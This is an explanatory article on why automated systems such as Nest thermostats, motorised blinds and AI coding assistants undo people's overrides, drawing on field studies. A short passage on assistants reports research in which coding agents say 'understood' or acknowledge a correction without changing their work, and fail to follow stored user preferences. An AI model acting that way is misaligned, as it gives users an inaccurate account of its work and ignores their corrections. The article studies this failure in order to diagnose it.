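# Why adaptive assistants silently undo user corrections, and how to make overrides persist

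## Overrides, setpoints and the ways a correction comes undone

An *override* is an action that replaces what an automated system is doing, or is about to do, with a person's own choice. For example, a resident turns up the heating, or an office worker raises a blind that a motor has just lowered. With AI assistants, an override is called a *correction*, and it can be an edit, an instruction or a retraction that replaces the assistant's output or one of its assumptions. After many overrides, the system later returns to its earlier behaviour, often without notice, and the person has to work out what happened or make the correction again.

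In 2012, Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people who lived with the Nest, a thermostat that builds its own schedule from its users' adjustments, for *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*. One participant set the temperature to 75°F for the evening and complained that the device would not leave it there: "Don't turn it back to something else." Yang and Newman do not report what had changed the temperature, and it could have been any of several quite different things.

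### What sets the temperature

The *setpoint* is the temperature a thermostat is set to maintain. The thermostat runs the heating or cooling until the room reaches that temperature, then switches the equipment on and off to stay close to it. A programmable thermostat repeats a stored schedule of setpoints, which changes only when someone edits it. ENERGY STAR, the US government's efficiency label, suggested such a schedule in a draft specification from about 2003. On winter weekdays, the setpoint was no more than 70°F from 6 a.m., 62°F from 8 a.m., 70°F again from 6 p.m. and 62°F from 10 p.m. A person can override any of these settings by hand, and the US Department of Energy notes that this leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

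Manufacturers often call an override a "hold", but the meaning varies. Honeywell Home's *What is temporary hold?* distinguishes a temporary hold, which lasts until the next scheduled change, from a permanent hold, which lasts indefinitely. On current Nest models a hold also blocks automatic changes, but according to Google's *Hold the temperature on your thermostat* it can last at most 24 hours unless the user is holding an energy-saving temperature. The older learning models have no hold feature. Permanent holds have been popular. *How People Actually Use Thermostats* (Meier, Aragon and colleagues, 2010) cites monitoring data from 35,471 programmable thermostats, of which 53% were in hold mode and so no longer following their schedules.

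A learning thermostat, unlike a programmable one, writes its own schedule. This *learned schedule* is a timetable of setpoints that the system infers from past behaviour. An override therefore changes the temperature tonight and may also change it next week, though the user might want only one of these effects. Two people can turn the dial by the same amount for different reasons. Someone who warms the house for a visitor is making an *exception*, an override meant for one occasion, which the system should not learn. Someone who has started to feel the cold has a *lasting preference*, which the system should follow until the user changes it.

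Many thermostats also have automatic modes, each with its own setpoint. The most common relies on occupancy sensing, which uses a motion sensor or the location of the resident's phone to detect whether anyone is home. The original Nest went into "Auto-Away" after about two hours without movement near the device. One of Yang and Newman's participants, working at home, noticed the house getting warm, found the thermostat at about 80°F and put it back to 73°F by hand. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (Kane and Sharma, 2019) lists four kinds of setpoint change in logs from another brand, ecobee: those made by a schedule, those triggered by motion sensors or phone location, those sent by the electricity company at times of high demand, and those made by hand.

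### Reversion, silent and otherwise

A *reversion* is the system's return to its earlier behaviour after an override. A *silent reversion* is one that the system does not announce when it happens and the user cannot easily trace afterwards. Yang and Newman observed that the Nest's output was mostly invisible, in that people noticed the changes it made after the fact or never. This invisibility is a design choice, since the fourth-generation model can notify the user whenever it alters the schedule, or ask for approval first, according to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*. Such notifications improve *legibility*, meaning how easily a user can see what is in force, who set it, and when and why it will end.

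Reversion is often what the user wants. The host whose visitor has gone home would be annoyed if the house stayed warm. Some overrides also don't correct a system error. In the single-occupant homes that Kane and Sharma studied, over half of manual changes replaced a setting the same person had made earlier, and only about 30% followed a scheduled "Home" or "Sleep" setting. People change their minds or misjudge what will feel comfortable, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of how often a system undoes corrections.

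### Five ways a correction comes undone

The simplest way a correction comes undone is *expiry*, when an override ends as planned after a set time or at a set event. Under the ENERGY STAR schedule, a resident who chooses 75°F at 8 p.m. loses that setting at 10 p.m., when the night setting begins. Similarly, a correction given to a chat assistant without memory across sessions expires when the conversation ends. Users do not always expect this. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a user who asked an assistant to recover an earlier instruction, and the assistant replied that each interaction was stateless.

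An override may also last as long as it should and still never be learned. At first, the Nest adds every adjustment to its schedule. After about a week, according to Google's *How Nest thermostats learn*, it learns only from a pattern of at least two similar changes, so a single evening at 75°F doesn't change the schedule for later evenings. The equivalent in a coding agent is a correction that the user retypes every morning. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, recommends putting such repeated corrections in a file of standing instructions, which the agent loads at the start of each session.

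Later input can overwrite a correction the system has learned. The Nest changes its schedule for all five weekdays after two similar adjustments on consecutive weekdays. If the resident's 75°F is in the learned schedule and a guest turns the dial to 68°F on Monday and Tuesday evening, the guest's temperature can replace it for all five days. AI agents that store their memory as text and rewrite it as they go face a similar risk. *KEEPER* (2026) records a run in which an agent's memory placed it in the bathroom when it was in the kitchen. One update corrected the location, and a later update made it wrong again. The evidence for that correction came from the agent's surroundings, not from a person, but a user's correction stored in the same text would be subject to the same rewriting.

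Sometimes the override is still stored but another rule takes precedence. When a Nest thermostat detects no one at home, it switches to an energy-saving temperature, which Google ranks above the regular schedule, so a resident who sits still out of the sensor's range can lose a learned 75°F. Google's *Nest Thermostat Temperature Adjustment Features* describes Rush Hour Rewards, a program that lets the electricity company shift the temperature in enrolled homes by up to 4°F, typically for three to four hours. For AI assistants, *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a software layer that stores users' corrections as rules for later tasks and includes a reminder that current instructions and required output formats outrank those rules. A user who once asked the agent to explain important tradeoffs may get no explanation when the next task prescribes a format with no room for one.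 Anthropic explains that Claude Code also loads organisation-wide instructions that an IT department manages.

Finally, the record of the correction can be lost. Resetting the learning on a fourth-generation Nest permanently erases the learned temperature preferences, and so does clearing the weekly schedule, which a user might do for an unrelated reason. In a long Claude Code session, corrections can be lost through compaction, which Anthropic describes as replacing the conversation with a structured summary. A correction that existed only in the conversation is lost unless the summary includes it. One way to prevent this is to store corrections separately. The academic search tool in *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) saves each correction as its own record and inserts all of them into the prompt every time it regenerates a text.

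### One symptom, five remedies

These cases all look the same to a resident who set the thermostat to 75°F and later finds it at 68°F, but their remedies have little in common.

| Cause | What happened to the 75°F | What would keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The next scheduled setting replaced it | A hold with a later end time |
| Never learned | It applied once and did not enter the schedule | Repeating it the next day, or adding it to the schedule by hand |
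| Overwritten | Later adjustments changed the learned schedule | Requiring approval for schedule changes, or turning learning off |
| Another rule | An away mode or a utility program took precedence | Turning off that mode or leaving that program |
| Record lost | A reset erased it | Entering it again, and keeping a copy elsewhere |

Choosing the wrong row can make matters worse. Suppose an away mode caused the change, but the resident blames the learning feature and turns it off. The away mode continues, because Google gives it a separate switch. On the older learning models, turning learning off also means that an adjustment lasts only until the next scheduled change, and the thermostat will not add it to the schedule however often the resident repeats it. Editing the schedule directly is safer on those models because, according to Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat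 schedule*, the learning feature does not change manual schedule edits.

In practice, people guess which feature is responsible. In *Nest thermostat changes the temperature setting by itself to 60F*, a post on Google's support forum, Gary18 reports turning off both the presence feature and the learning and resetting the schedule, and says the thermostat still changed its own setting afterwards. A single forum post doesn't show how common this is, but switching things off one after another and waiting is a recognisable method.

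People can also guess wrong and never find out. *Genie* (Balaji, Koh and colleagues, 2016) studied thermostats in a university building over 21 months. One weekend worker believed that the air conditioning stopped because the sensors had detected no motion. But the system was not connected to the motion sensors. It switched off two hours after someone pressed the button. Pressing the button again worked, so nothing contradicted the worker's theory. The five causes are not exhaustive. Some thermostats in the same building registered setpoint changes in the middle of the night that no user had made, and one recorded an impossible jump of 12°F. These were faults that no choice of settings would have fixed.

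### Why thermostats, and where the comparison fails

Homes and offices are useful places to study overrides because people there make many small corrections to the same device over a long time, while mostly thinking about something else. Kane and Sharma counted an average of 0.9 manual changes a day in single-occupant homes, but they included only homes with at least ten such changes on record, which leaves out the many people who never touch the dial. Méndez, Meier and colleagues, in *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (2026), examined nine years of data from 1,263 Californian thermostats and put 63.4% of them in a group that used only the factory schedules, with no drift in the settings from year to year. In the *Genie* building, 81% of the office zones saw fewer than five interactions a month.

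The devices also keep records, which matters because people's accounts are unreliable. When Meier and colleagues surveyed 20 low-income families in Wisconsin, 85% said they used the programming features, but photographs of the thermostats showed 30% running a program and 45% in hold. An ecobee log has an entry every five minutes and can show whether a schedule, a sensor, the utility or a person changed the setpoint.

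The comparison with AI assistants is weakest on *scope*, the times, places, people and tasks to which an override applies. A setpoint is one number for one heating zone, and the main uncertainty is how long and on which days it should apply. An instruction in ordinary language leaves much more unclear. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a coding agent to clean up temporary files before finishing. The instruction could apply to this project or to every project, and it might or might not cover files that the user created. They point out that some corrections express general expectations while others belong to a single project or situation. Users can specify the scope in words, such as "only in this project", which they can't do with a thermostat, but most people leave it out when they are busy.

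Thermostats and assistants also differ in *persistence*, meaning how long an override lasts and which events it survives. Most thermostat overrides end at a set time that the resident can look up, while an assistant's corrections tend to end at events such as a new session or a compaction, and the user may not know when these happen.

The more serious difference is that an assistant can have a correction on record and not follow it. A working thermostat set to 75°F heats the room to 75°F if the equipment can manage it. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 19 coding tasks, with 29 checks of whether the agent respected a user's earlier preference. Agents that retrieved past corrections from the memory system Mem0 passed only 42.5% of the checks. Giving agents the full list of rules directly raised compliance to only 55.0%, and giving them rules with an explicit scope and a test for compliance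 raised it to 70.1%. The test is small, and its designers were making the case for their own tool, but those limitations can't easily explain why agents failed 45% of the checks when they had been given all the rules.

An assistant's reply is also an unreliable sign of whether it has applied a correction. A thermostat that shows 75°F has 75°F as its setpoint, but a coding agent that answers "understood" may deliver the work unchanged. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) reports that on coding tasks, models acknowledged corrections 7.1 percentage points more often than they revised their work. On writing tasks, they revised their work in 94.3% of cases but acknowledged only 84.0% of corrections.

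## What households found when they lived with learning thermostats

The Nest went on sale in October 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. It was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Most earlier research on adaptive homes had used laboratories or prototypes, so Yang and Newman looked for people who had bought a Nest and were living with it.

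### Nineteen homes and the first Nest

Between February and September 2012, Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people from 19 households in eight states, nearly always by phone and for about 45 minutes at a time. The main user in ten of the homes also kept a diary for three weeks, recording when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and what they thought of it. Once a week the diarists uploaded screenshots of the learned schedule and of the Energy History, which shows when the heating or cooling had run, so the researchers could compare what people wrote with what the thermostat had done. Eight of the ten diary households had owned their Nest for less than three weeks when they started, so the diaries mostly cover the first weeks of learning.

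The participants were not typical residents. Of the 19 main users, 18 were men and 12 worked in software or digital design, and the group was fairly affluent. Yang and Newman tried to find more women who had bought a Nest, but had little success. They interviewed a second person in only four homes. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Technically skilled people should understand a new gadget better than most, but they also play with it more, which gives the learning feature more input to misinterpret.

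### Two opposite complaints

In February, a software designer in California said his Nest worked well and seemed to suit him. By August he was thinking of uninstalling it. His pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, had come to visit, and the family turned the temperature down for her. The thermostat then made the lower setting part of its daily routine. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he said. He added that his family didn't live by the clock. This was a more basic problem, because the first Nest could only learn temperatures for particular times, and he changed the temperature in response to events.

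An interaction designer in Michigan, the participant who wanted the temperature to stay at 75°F for the evening, had the opposite complaint. This user felt that the Nest ignored input, called it "arrogant" and asked whether some setting would make it less so.

Yang and Newman attribute both complaints to the thermostat's lack of information about why someone changed the temperature. The two users wanted rather similar things. The Californian wanted a lower temperature for the length of a visit, and the user in Michigan wanted a higher one for at least an evening. The complaints could also be read as the thermostat learning too quickly in one home and too slowly in the other. Slower learning might have spared the Californian, but it would not have helped that evening in Michigan, where the problem was how long the override lasted.

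People who often adjusted the temperature to suit changing circumstances had more of these problems than people with regular habits. This weakens the case for a learning thermostat, since a household with regular habits could also manage with a fixed schedule.

### Theories about what the thermostat was doing

Participants had little information to help them work out the rules. An interaction designer, also in Michigan, couldn't tell whether the thermostat was still learning. He wrote in his diary that the instructions "basically ask for trust, (perhaps before trust is earned)", and concluded that entering a schedule by hand would be easier.

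Other participants acted on theories that were probably wrong. The man who found his home at about 80°F while he was working there turned off Auto-Away. He then walked past the thermostat once an hour for six hours to make sure it detected him, although he had already disabled the feature that used that detection. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. He regretted turning Auto-Away off but left it off because he expected it to fail again.

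An optometrist in Texas had the reverse problem. His thermostat's Auto-Away feature hardly ever came on. In the first weeks it had come on while he and his wife were at home, and they had pressed the thermostat to cancel it. He suspected that they had done this too often and had taught the device to stop. Months later he decided that the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting movement. His first theory was sensible, because the device learned from corrections and nothing told him which of its features did so.

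A software developer in Minnesota deleted some temporary changes that the Nest had added to his schedule, and afterwards it stopped learning from his adjustments. He never found out why, but said it was "probably my fault" because the learning had worked until then. Yang and Newman do not identify the cause either. He typed in schedule entries to replace the missing learning, and if the first version of the Nest, like later ones, left manual edits alone, those entries may have helped keep the learning from resuming. He had corrected the thermostat in a reasonable way but came away thinking he had broken it. Users who reach that conclusion have little reason to report a fault.

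### Workarounds, and the people who were satisfied

Many participants kept the learning feature and supervised it, most commonly by editing the learned schedule, which often contained far more changes than they wanted. One diarist found that the Nest had produced a schedule three days after he installed it, and he rewrote that schedule three days later. Another participant removed small changes from the schedule.

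Before his thermostat stopped learning, the developer in Minnesota began limiting his own overrides. In his first week he had adjusted the temperature constantly, because it was fun, and the resulting schedule was "all over the map". He erased it and from then on made no more than about three changes a day, so that the thermostat would have less to learn. People normally override a thermostat to make a room comfortable now, but he held back because of how each change might affect the following week.

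A professor in Colorado set his schedule by hand to keep the Nest from learning from his family, who he thought chose needlessly high or low temperatures. Yang and Newman interviewed no one else in the household, and his relatives might have described their adjustments as corrections.

Even so, Yang and Newman write that more than half of the participants thought the Nest remembered their settings "well enough". They name nine such people and eight who found that the learning did not work well, so the nine are a majority of those 17 but not of all 23 participants. Many of the nine kept regular hours or steady temperatures and were willing to fix the schedule themselves when it went wrong. Several of the eight also left the learning on, as long as it didn't drastically change the settings they had entered by hand.

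Most participants liked the product overall, largely because it was easier to use than their old thermostats. One woman had worn a sweatshirt indoors in summer because her old thermostat was too confusing to adjust. With the Nest she could change the temperature from her phone, so for the first time she was able to override it. Someone can be grateful for that and still be unimpressed by the learning, and a satisfaction score for the whole device would hide the difference.

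Many participants could not say whether they had saved energy. In four of the ten diary homes, Auto-Away failed at least once to turn on while everyone was out, so the system heated or cooled an empty house. Later research on larger samples gives some support to the participants' doubts. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026), an economics paper based on data from ecobee thermostats, cites a 2021 study in which smart thermostats alone saved no energy, partly because users overrode them.

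### More than a year later

Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, in *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (2014), compared the Nest owners with 16 people who had conventional thermostats, half manual and half programmable. The comparison group kept diaries for three weeks in autumn 2011. To see what had changed for the Nest owners, the researchers interviewed 15 people from nine of the original Nest households in August and September 2013, 12 to 21 months after installation.

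People with conventional thermostats made little use of schedules. One regularly waited up to two hours for his home to cool down because he had never tried the programming button. A woman with a manual thermostat usually raised it from 64°F to 70°F when she came home in winter. Once she forgot, and she didn't notice that the setting was 6°F too low until her husband had remarked on the cold two days in a row. Her story suggests that room temperature is a weak signal that a setting is wrong, so users could miss a silent reversion.

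New Nest owners paid much more attention. They looked at the Energy History, adjusted their schedules and checked what the thermostat had added. A sales manager in Texas set 75°F on a Wednesday and later saw that the Nest had copied the setting to the other four weekdays. He could trace the copies because the schedule recorded where the Wednesday setting had come from. He looked at the schedule now and then to remove entries he didn't want.

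This attention did not last. By the follow-up, many participants couldn't remember when they had last opened the schedule or the Energy History, and only two said explicitly that they still paid attention in order to save energy. One man, who had not checked either feature for about a year, said, "I just have faith in it." When the interviewers asked why, he mentioned that it was computerised and lit up when he put his hand near it. He trusted the device because of how it looked, and had no recent information about what it was doing.

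Yang and colleagues asked the participants to look at their current schedules and histories, and people in four of the nine households got a surprise:

- The man who had once walked past his thermostat every hour now said that it didn't need babysitting. His history showed the air conditioning running through a weekend when he was away. He had set the thermostat to Away, whose temperature was still 80°F, although his ordinary schedule let the house reach 85°F when he was out.
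- The optometrist had left on a Friday, confirmed on his phone that the Nest was in Away mode and assumed that it would stay there. The cooling came on during the weekend, and he did not know why.
- A woman in California explained that the Nest sensed when the family was home and knew what temperature they liked. Her husband then discovered that one of their two thermostats had no schedule at all, even though its learning feature was on.

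Without the interviews, these people would probably have kept believing that everything worked. The optometrist's case comes closest to a silent reversion, since the Away setting he had checked did not last and nothing alerted him. However, his house and the first man's were empty at the time, so the failures wasted energy but made no one uncomfortable. The follow-up shows that people stop checking, but not that they fail to notice when a thermostat undoes a temperature they chose for a room they are sitting in.

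The study's comparison with conventional thermostats is less convincing than the decline it found over time, because people who had just paid $249 for a thermostat were likely to be more enthusiastic than the comparison group whatever the device did. The decline was observed in the same households, although ten of the original 19 did not take part in the follow-up.

### Three thermostats in Southampton

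Neither study of the Nest could separate the effects of learning from those of a good screen and a phone app. A field trial in England came closer by varying how the thermostat handled a user's input. Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *It is too Hot*, built three thermostats that ran on a tablet and installed them in 30 homes, ten per design, for four weeks in February and March 2015.

All three adjusted the heating to a simulated energy price that changed every half hour, between 5p and 35p. Each household received a budget of £100, from which the researchers deducted the cost of its heating, and it kept whatever was left. The designs differed in how the thermostat arrived at a temperature for each price:

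- **Manual.** Residents set four sliders that fixed the temperature for different price levels. The plus and minus buttons moved the current setpoint by half a degree.
- **Direct learning.** An algorithm estimated the temperature that the resident preferred at each price. It counted every press of a button as noisy evidence, so a resident might have to press several times to move the setpoint by half a degree.
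- **Indirect learning.** The algorithm was the same, but the thermostat first applied the chosen temperature for 60 minutes while the screen showed a countdown. After that it switched to the learned temperature for whatever the price then was.

Every design also had a "boost" button, which turned the heating on for an hour. In the two learning designs, the algorithm did not learn from the button, so residents could use it to make exceptions, such as on cold mornings. Some also used it to heat the house while energy was cheap. It would not have helped the Californian family with the visiting daughter, because it could only add heat.

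The exit interviews, held in 26 of the homes, were far more positive than the interviews about the Nest. All the participants were happy for the thermostat to respond to prices on their behalf, and they mostly felt in control. One man said he was glad to hand over the task "as long as it's very straightforward for me to override". He had the manual design, as did the woman whom Alan and colleagues quote on ordering the system to do things for her, so both were praising automation that followed rules they had set themselves. Two of the people with direct learning were less pleased. One came home to an overheated house and guessed that the thermostat had learned something from the price. The other wanted to make more of the decisions herself.

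The countdown showed residents exactly when their override would end, but most of those with indirect learning misunderstood what would happen next. They thought the thermostat would return to the temperature they had saved earlier, when it actually went to a learned temperature that depended on the price. Some participants also wrongly believed that the thermostat was learning their preferences for times of day. This mistake was more common with indirect learning, and two of the people who made it were PhD students in computer science. An antiques dealer with the direct design described what the system learned more accurately, having noticed that it took about four presses to move the setpoint by half a degree.

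Alan and colleagues suggest that seeing the algorithm's output immediately helped people understand the algorithm. If so, there is a trade-off, because the design that people understood better was also the one that did not do what they asked at the first press. The study had only ten homes per design, so the suggestion needs testing.

People can trace a change quickly when its cause is on the screen. A woman with the manual thermostat found her home freezing and thought the heating had broken. Then she saw on the screen that the price was 35p, understood what had happened and raised the lowest setpoint. The optometrist in Texas spent months on a similar puzzle.

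### How far small studies can be trusted

Interviews with a few dozen people can show that a problem exists and how it comes about. One clear case is enough to show that a temperature a visitor chose can end up in a family's schedule. But these interviews can't show how often this happens, and the counts in these studies (nine people satisfied, four households surprised) are not estimates for thermostat owners in general. Interviews also can't always identify the cause. The optometrist and the developer in Minnesota did not know what their thermostats had done, so asking them more questions would not have helped.

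In the Southampton logs, residents changed the setpoint from the home screen an average of 36.7 times with the manual design, 13.3 times with direct learning and 18.5 times with indirect learning. Alan and colleagues found no significant difference between the designs. The standard deviation in the manual group was 52.8, so a few households that changed the setpoint often could account for the gap. The participants also knew that the trial would end after a month, and they were earning money from it. In the follow-up of the Nest owners, the overconfidence appeared only after a year or more.

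The devices are out of date. The Southampton thermostats were research prototypes, and Google has redesigned the Nest. After its first week, the Nest now waits for a pattern before changing its schedule, so the sales manager's single Wednesday setting should not spread to four other days. The daughter's visit is a harder case because a family hosting a guest for several days would probably repeat the change often enough to create a pattern.

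### Newer field evidence

Later research has not replaced these interviews. In *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026) reviewed 541 studies of home heating and still cite Yang and Newman's work for the finding that learning controls can leave residents confused. They note that few studies combine long-term control logs with accounts from everyone in the household. Without both, it is hard to tell whether an override corrected a bad prediction, settled a disagreement or kept the bill down.

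Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2024) came closest to such a combination in *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*. In autumn 2023 they sent short questionnaires to the phones of adults in 20 homes in Massachusetts and Colorado, some at random times and some just after a person had adjusted the thermostat, so that they didn't have to rely on what people remembered weeks later. Of 220 responses that gave a reason for an action, 118 mentioned being too hot or too cold and 19 mentioned another person. Only 16 or 18 described a routine (the paper gives both figures).

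The reasons also covered actions such as opening a window or changing clothes, and the volunteers were not a random sample. Someone who feels cold at seven every morning may also never describe it as a routine. Still, the result fits the Californian's complaint that his family did not live by the clock, and data from many more homes support it. In *How users overriding smart thermostats affects energy performance*, an interview published by ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, a researcher describes looking for thermostats that people overrode repeatedly under similar conditions, hoping to predict the overrides. The conditions turned out to be very different, and most thermostats had few overrides to learn from.

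Households rarely overrode the system in two recent British trials, but these tested control by an outside operator, not learning thermostats. Nesta's *The future of heat* reports on a trial in which an operator controlled people's heat pumps between January and April 2025 to reduce demand from 4 p.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays. The manual override rate was 1–2%, and 60% of participants noticed no difference in comfort. pv magazine's *Field trial shows third-party control of residential heat pumps can provide grid flexibility* (2025) describes a similar trial by the University of Southampton and the energy company Good Energy, with 30 test buildings and 30 control buildings. Residents asked to override the operator in 2.7% of possible cases, and the interventions lasted between 30 minutes and two hours.

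Low figures like these suggest that people tolerate brief changes that hardly affect them. Not all figures are this low. Pathak and colleagues cite an American evaluation in which up to 30% of households overrode their utility's adjustments, though a share of households is not comparable with a share of cases. Also, none of these systems was trying to learn a schedule from the overrides, which is what caused problems for the Nest owners.

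The newest interviews cover whole families, which Yang and Newman mostly could not reach. *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026) examines how parents and children in Taiwan manage energy at home. The families make exceptions to their own rules and return to manual control when the automation doesn't suit them. In some homes, the children monitor the devices or act as the technical go-between. When asked to imagine better smart homes, family members wanted to keep manual overrides and exceptions.

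## What office workers did when automated blinds moved against their wishes

*Building automation and perceived control* (Meerbeek, te Kulve and colleagues, 2014) followed 40 offices in a building in Eindhoven, the Netherlands, for five months. The offices had motorised venetian blinds outside the windows, and occupants could override them by hand or switch off the automatic mode. In a majority of the offices, occupants had switched it off permanently. One Nest owner similarly turned off Auto-Away and left it off, even when he regretted the decision.

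### Forty offices in Eindhoven

The blinds moved 3,433 times during the study, an average of 0.86 times per office per day. Users started 73.6% of these movements. The other movements, about 900, were automatic, or roughly one per office every four or five days.

The 73.6% figure is high partly because so many people had switched off the automatic mode, after which the blinds moved only when someone moved them. It doesn't measure the share of automatic movements that people reversed. An earlier field study by Reinhart and Voss (2003) measured reversals directly. *Automatic vs Manual Control Strategy for Window Blinds and Ceiling Lights* (Lolli, Nocente and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the blinds in that study came down automatically to keep the sun out, occupants raised them again in 88% of cases. The same occupants accepted it when the system raised the blinds.

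Meerbeek and colleagues identified four types of user, one that kept the automatic mode and three that worked the blinds by hand. According to Lolli and colleagues, most participants switched the automatic mode off because they felt it did not work as they wished. About 70% said they used or adjusted the blinds to reduce glare, and only 5% mentioned heat. In *Influence of Automated Façades on Occupants*, a review of 26 studies, De la Barra, Luna-Navarro and colleagues (2022) note that the Dutch occupants moved the blinds to see outside and to shut out distracting sights. They did not worry about privacy because they were on the third floor.

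A single rule can't easily satisfy these wishes, since a blind that stops glare also blocks the view. The weather only modestly predicted what people wanted. The correlation between hours of sunshine and users lowering the blinds was 0.354, so sunshine accounted for about an eighth of the variation.

Meerbeek and colleagues found that office workers who switched off the automation rated their comfort slightly lower than those who kept it on. Manual control may have made them less comfortable, or the people with the most glare may have been the ones who switched off. Because the workers chose their own mode, comparing the two groups can't distinguish between these explanations.

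### What switching off cost in energy

In a follow-up paper, *Impact of blinds usage on energy consumption*, Meerbeek, van Druenen and colleagues fed the recorded behaviour of the four types of user into a simulation of the building's heating and cooling. Average energy use was 871 for occupants who used the automatic mode and 2,573 for the three manual groups, almost three times as much. The paper gives both figures in watts per day, which is not a unit of energy, so the ratio is more useful than the amounts.

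The difference is plausible because people who adjust their blinds for glare have little reason to lower them in an empty room that is heating up. But the result comes from a simulation of one building and covers only heating and cooling. Lowering the blinds more often may also lead people to turn on the lights.

### Correcting one action or disabling the automation

The Dutch occupants could object in two ways. They could raise a blind that had just come down, which corrected one action and left the automation running, or they could switch off the automatic mode, which also stopped every later automatic movement, including ones they would have liked. In the building that Reinhart and Voss studied, disabling the automation to stop the blinds coming down would also have stopped them going up, a movement people did not mind.

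Each override is evidence of what a person wants in particular conditions. Disabling the automation also means that a learning system gets no more overrides of its own actions, and the switch-off doesn't show whether the person disliked one rule or all of them.

If an override holds only until the blinds next move automatically, a person with a lasting preference has to keep repeating it or turn off the whole system, which stays off. Turning it off is reasonable even for someone who objects to only one rule.

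### Rooms with no override

Two test-room studies examined what happens when people can't correct the blinds at all. At the Swiss university EPFL, Brambilla, Alavi and colleagues (2017), in *Our Inherent Desire for Control*, had 19 people spend an hour in each of two identical offices, with half starting in each room. In the manual room, they could open the window and set the shading. The automated room had mechanical ventilation, and they could not open the window or override the system.

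After an hour, participants rated the manual room at 0.64 overall and the automated room at 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1. For thermal comfort, the scores were 0.64 and 0.56. None of the differences in comfort was statistically significant. The automated shading and ventilation never came on during the sessions, so nobody experienced an unwanted movement.

Seven participants reported higher satisfaction or comfort in the manual room, and only three of them had touched the window. Brambilla and colleagues suggest that the mere possibility of control works as a placebo. The evidence for this is weak, because only seven people reported the effect and the difference could be due to chance.

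Lolli and colleagues gave 11 people office work in two small test cells in Trondheim over 19 days. A computer controlled the blind and ceiling lights in one cell, while participants used wall switches in the other. A questionnaire appeared on their screens every half hour.

People with the switches rated the light "just right" 81% of the time, compared with 67% in the automated cell. People in the automated cell recorded 54 wishes for changes they could not make. Of these, 28 concerned the blind, and most of those people wanted it lower. In the manual cell, only two such wishes concerned the blind. People reported headaches 19 times in the automated cell and three times in the manual one. Participants mostly blamed the temperature, although the two cells differed by only 0.2°C on average.

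However, the automated blind followed a questionable rule, starting to come down only when the light on the desk passed 3,000 lux. The researchers had tried 2,000 lux, but the fabric was so dark that the ceiling lights then came on, so they raised the threshold and accepted a risk of more glare. The automated cell was therefore brighter on average, at 1,578 lux against 1,120 in the manual one. Its occupants had both less control and worse light, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The compromise didn't save electricity either, since the ceiling lights used 8.6 kWh in the automated cell and 3.4 kWh in the manual one. The energy advantage of automation in the Dutch simulation evidently depends on the rules that control the blinds.

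### An override that lasted half an hour

The results look different when workers can override the automation. In *Semi-automated vs manually controlled dynamic facades*, a 2023 study led from TU Delft, Luna-Navarro, Lori and colleagues observed 11 volunteers in an open-plan office in Vittorio Veneto, Italy. The office had a south-west-facing glass wall with blinds inside it. The blinds worked automatically for 17 days, only by hand for the next 17, and automatically again for another 17.

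During the automatic periods, the slats tilted to block the sun when it was in view and strong enough, and otherwise returned to horizontal. The volunteers could override them from a touchscreen near their desks. An override suspended the automation for 30 minutes.

The volunteers were generally more satisfied with the automatic periods. They were also significantly more satisfied with their personal control in those periods, even though they alone moved the blinds in the manual period. This is probably because the automation acted before the sun became a nuisance, while people working the blinds by hand waited until they had glare. At the desks nearest the glass, the temperature exceeded 27°C for 73 hours in the manual period, compared with 12 and 19 hours in the two automatic ones. Satisfaction with control correlated with satisfaction with temperature and daylight, so some volunteers may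 have been rating their comfort when asked about control.

The volunteers reported the most discomfort in the first automatic period, though often because the air conditioning made them cold. In both automatic periods they complained about missing daylight and views, and they split evenly on whether the automated system was disruptive. They also wanted it to react faster. It waited 15 minutes before each action so that passing clouds would not keep the blinds moving.

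The study covered only eleven people in one office, and the second automatic period had much less sun than the other two periods. Two of the four researchers worked for Permasteelisa, a façade manufacturer. The temperature readings, however, do not depend on anyone's opinion of automation.

A pilot experiment with 26 participants also gives automation some support. Bakker, Hoes-van Oeffelen and colleagues (2014), in *User satisfaction and interaction with automated dynamic façades*, found no direct sign of a high risk of disturbance. Participants preferred occasional, distinct movements to smooth, more frequent ones. The researchers still called manual override necessary. De la Barra and colleagues similarly conclude in their review that people accept automation only if they can take control when they need to.

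### Controls that seemed to do nothing

An override has little value if people see no result. *Usability and comfort in Canadian offices* (Ouf, Tamas and O'Brien, 2019) reports on interviews with 170 university employees, conducted at their desks in 23 buildings on one campus in the summer of 2018. A central system ran the heating, cooling and ventilation, and many employees felt that adjusting their thermostat had no effect on the temperature. On average, employees rated their ability to adjust it 1.7 on a five-point scale, the lowest score for any control in the survey.

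About 88% of respondents found their building systems somewhat or too automated. The same share wanted more manual control, and nobody asked for more automation. These answers reflect frustration with one campus, where many complaints were about equipment that worked badly. Someone whose thermostat has no effect may call the building "too automated" when the problem is slow or faulty cooling.

Some occupants modified their offices. Two covered air vents with cheesecloth to catch dust, others removed bulbs from lights they could not dim, and one put paper over a fluorescent lamp, which created a fire hazard. People without a suitable control or an off switch can still work around a building system, and the system has no record of it.

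### Do failed corrections lead people to switch off?

The Dutch occupants blamed the way the system worked, so unwelcome movements probably contributed to their decision to disable the automation. This supports part of one possible reading of these studies, in which people first correct single actions, find that the corrections don't last, and then disable the automation.

People might turn off automated blinds even if no correction has failed. Someone might do so after the first unwelcome movement, without trying an override, or after growing tired of raising the blind every afternoon, even if it stayed up each time. The Nest owner turned off Auto-Away, although nothing in Yang and Newman's account suggests that his manual correction had failed.

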